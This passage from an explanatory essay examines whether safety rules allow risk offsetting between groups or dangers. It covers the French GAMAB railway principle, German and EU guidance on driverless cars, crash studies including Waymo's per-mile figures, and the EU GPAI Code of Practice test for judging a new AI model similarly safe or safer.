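Safety rules rarely mention these theories, but each rule implies an answer. The French railway principle known as GAMAB (*globalement au moins aussi bon*) requires a new guided transport system to be, globally, at least as safe as an equivalent existing system. The 1999 edition of the European railway standard EN 50126 explains that "globally" means the requirement does not concern any particular risk, so the supplier may decide how to distribute the total risk among different dangers.

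GAMAB therefore allows offsetting. An automatic metro that prevents ten deaths from collisions but adds four at the platform doors would pass, even if the victims at the doors were mostly elderly passengers who had been at little risk from collisions. The fictitious release would also pass, with an average of 42 compared with 52. Offsetting suits engineers, who often cannot reduce one danger without slightly increasing another, but it does not protect a group that is harmed each time.

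### Driverless cars

In 2017 an ethics commission set up by the German government proposed that regulators license automated driving systems only if they are expected to cause less harm than human drivers, which it called a positive balance of risks. The commission also prohibited offsetting one victim against another in an unavoidable accident, but said that general programming to reduce the number of injuries may be justifiable. It seems to have accepted offsetting among people whom nobody can identify in advance, and rejected it once a car has particular people in front of it.

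Philip Koopman, a specialist in driverless-car safety at Carnegie Mellon University, objects that a positive balance could shift risk to vulnerable road users. About 40,000 people a year die on American roads, including roughly 7,500 pedestrians. If driverless cars reduced other deaths by a third but doubled pedestrian deaths, the total would fall by about 3,300, which is a positive balance. Pedestrians would have a strong complaint, particularly those who never ride in a car. Few of them could accept the change beforehand, because most people know roughly how much they walk.

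In 2020, a group of experts advising the European Commission went further than the German commission. Besides a reduction in overall harm, they recommended that no category of road user, such as pedestrians, cyclists or passengers, should face more risk than with conventional driving. This answers Koopman's objection for the listed categories, but it still allows offsetting within a category, for example between adult and child pedestrians.

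Some evidence suggests that the effects of driverless cars vary with conditions. *A matched case-control analysis of autonomous vs human-driven vehicle accidents* (2024), by Mohamed Abdel-Aty and Shengxuan Ding, compared 2,100 crashes of vehicles with automated driving or driver assistance with 35,113 crashes of human-driven ones. It concluded that cars with automated driving were less likely to crash in most similar situations. But the odds that a crash involved such a car rather than a human-driven one were 5.25 times as high at dawn or dusk, and 1.98 times as high when turning.

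Many readers will take this to mean that driverless cars are five times as dangerous as human drivers at dusk, but crash records alone cannot show that. The study had no figures for how far each kind of car drove in each condition. If both did the same share of their driving at dawn and dusk, the result would mean

(driverless risk ÷ human risk at dawn or dusk) ÷ (driverless risk ÷ human risk at other times) = 5.25

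If driverless cars had 15% of the human crash rate outside dawn and dusk, they would have about 79% of it at dawn and dusk, so they would be safer than human drivers in both periods. They are more dangerous at dawn and dusk only if their rate at other times is above 19% of the human rate. For turning, the corresponding threshold is about 51%. The study is therefore evidence that the size of the benefit varies, but it does not establish that driverless cars are safer in some conditions and more dangerous in others.

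Figures per mile are more useful. In 2025 Kristofer Kusano and colleagues at the driverless-taxi company Waymo compared 56.7 million miles of its driving with estimates for human drivers in the same cities. Per mile, Waymo's cars were in 92% fewer crashes that injured pedestrians, 82% fewer that injured cyclists, and 82% fewer that injured motorcyclists. If these figures are right, the cars meet the stricter European recommendation for these three groups, and Koopman's objection does not apply to Waymo's cars. Waymo has an interest in the result, and another company's cars could perform very differently.

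### The EU's test for AI models

The EU's *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025), where GPAI stands for general-purpose AI, contains a test that a new model is no more dangerous than an older one. According to the European Commission, this part of the code concerns only the few companies that provide the most advanced models. A company that has signed it may treat a model as "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model if it meets three conditions:

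1. The company does not reasonably foresee any materially different way in which the risk could arise.
2. The model's scores on relevant benchmarks are all no higher than the reference model's, within a negligible margin of error. The company may disregard a small increase in capability that does not materially increase the risk.
3. No known difference between the models, and no other reasonable ground, suggests a material increase in the risk.

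The company must also leave a safety margin wide enough to allow for uncertainty, much as in a test against a margin. The reference model must have been on the market before the code appeared or have completed the full risk assessment. This should prevent risk from rising in small steps as each exempted model becomes the reference for the next.

The test defines a model as similarly safe or safer "with regard to a systemic risk", so a company has to compare the models separately on each of the four risks the code lists: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons or accidents; loss of control over a model; large-scale cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. The code doesn't combine these risks into a total, so less help with cyberattacks can't make up for more help with biological weapons. A lower score on one cyber benchmark also can't offset a higher score on another, because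 none of the model's scores may be higher than those of the model it is compared with.

The code is less clear about how far the exemptions extend. The requirement for outside evaluators applies to each risk separately, so a company could presumably skip them for manipulation but still need them for cyberattacks. The section on publishing summaries exempts a "similarly safe or safer model" without specifying a risk. Given the definition, the most sensible reading is that a model must qualify for every systemic risk before the company can skip the summary, but this is not explicit in the code.

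The test also allows some offsetting within a single risk, because a benchmark score is an average over many questions. If a model became less helpful to attackers who write in English and more helpful to those who write in Hebrew, a benchmark that pooled both languages could show no increase. The company would fail the third condition only if it knew of the difference, or had other grounds to expect one, and the difference materially increased the overall risk. The code does not require models to be equally safe for every language or group of users.

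If the two subgroups in the fictitious release were separate systemic risks, the effect of +30 would almost certainly fail the test, whatever happened in subgroup 1. A company that fails can still release its model, but it loses the exemptions and has to carry out the full assessment first, after which it may still find the higher risk acceptable. The French rule determines whether a railway system is safe enough, while the EU's test determines how much a company has to examine before it judges whether its model is safe enough. A strict rule against offsetting is easier to defend in the EU's test, because a good model that fails is examined more closely instead of banned.
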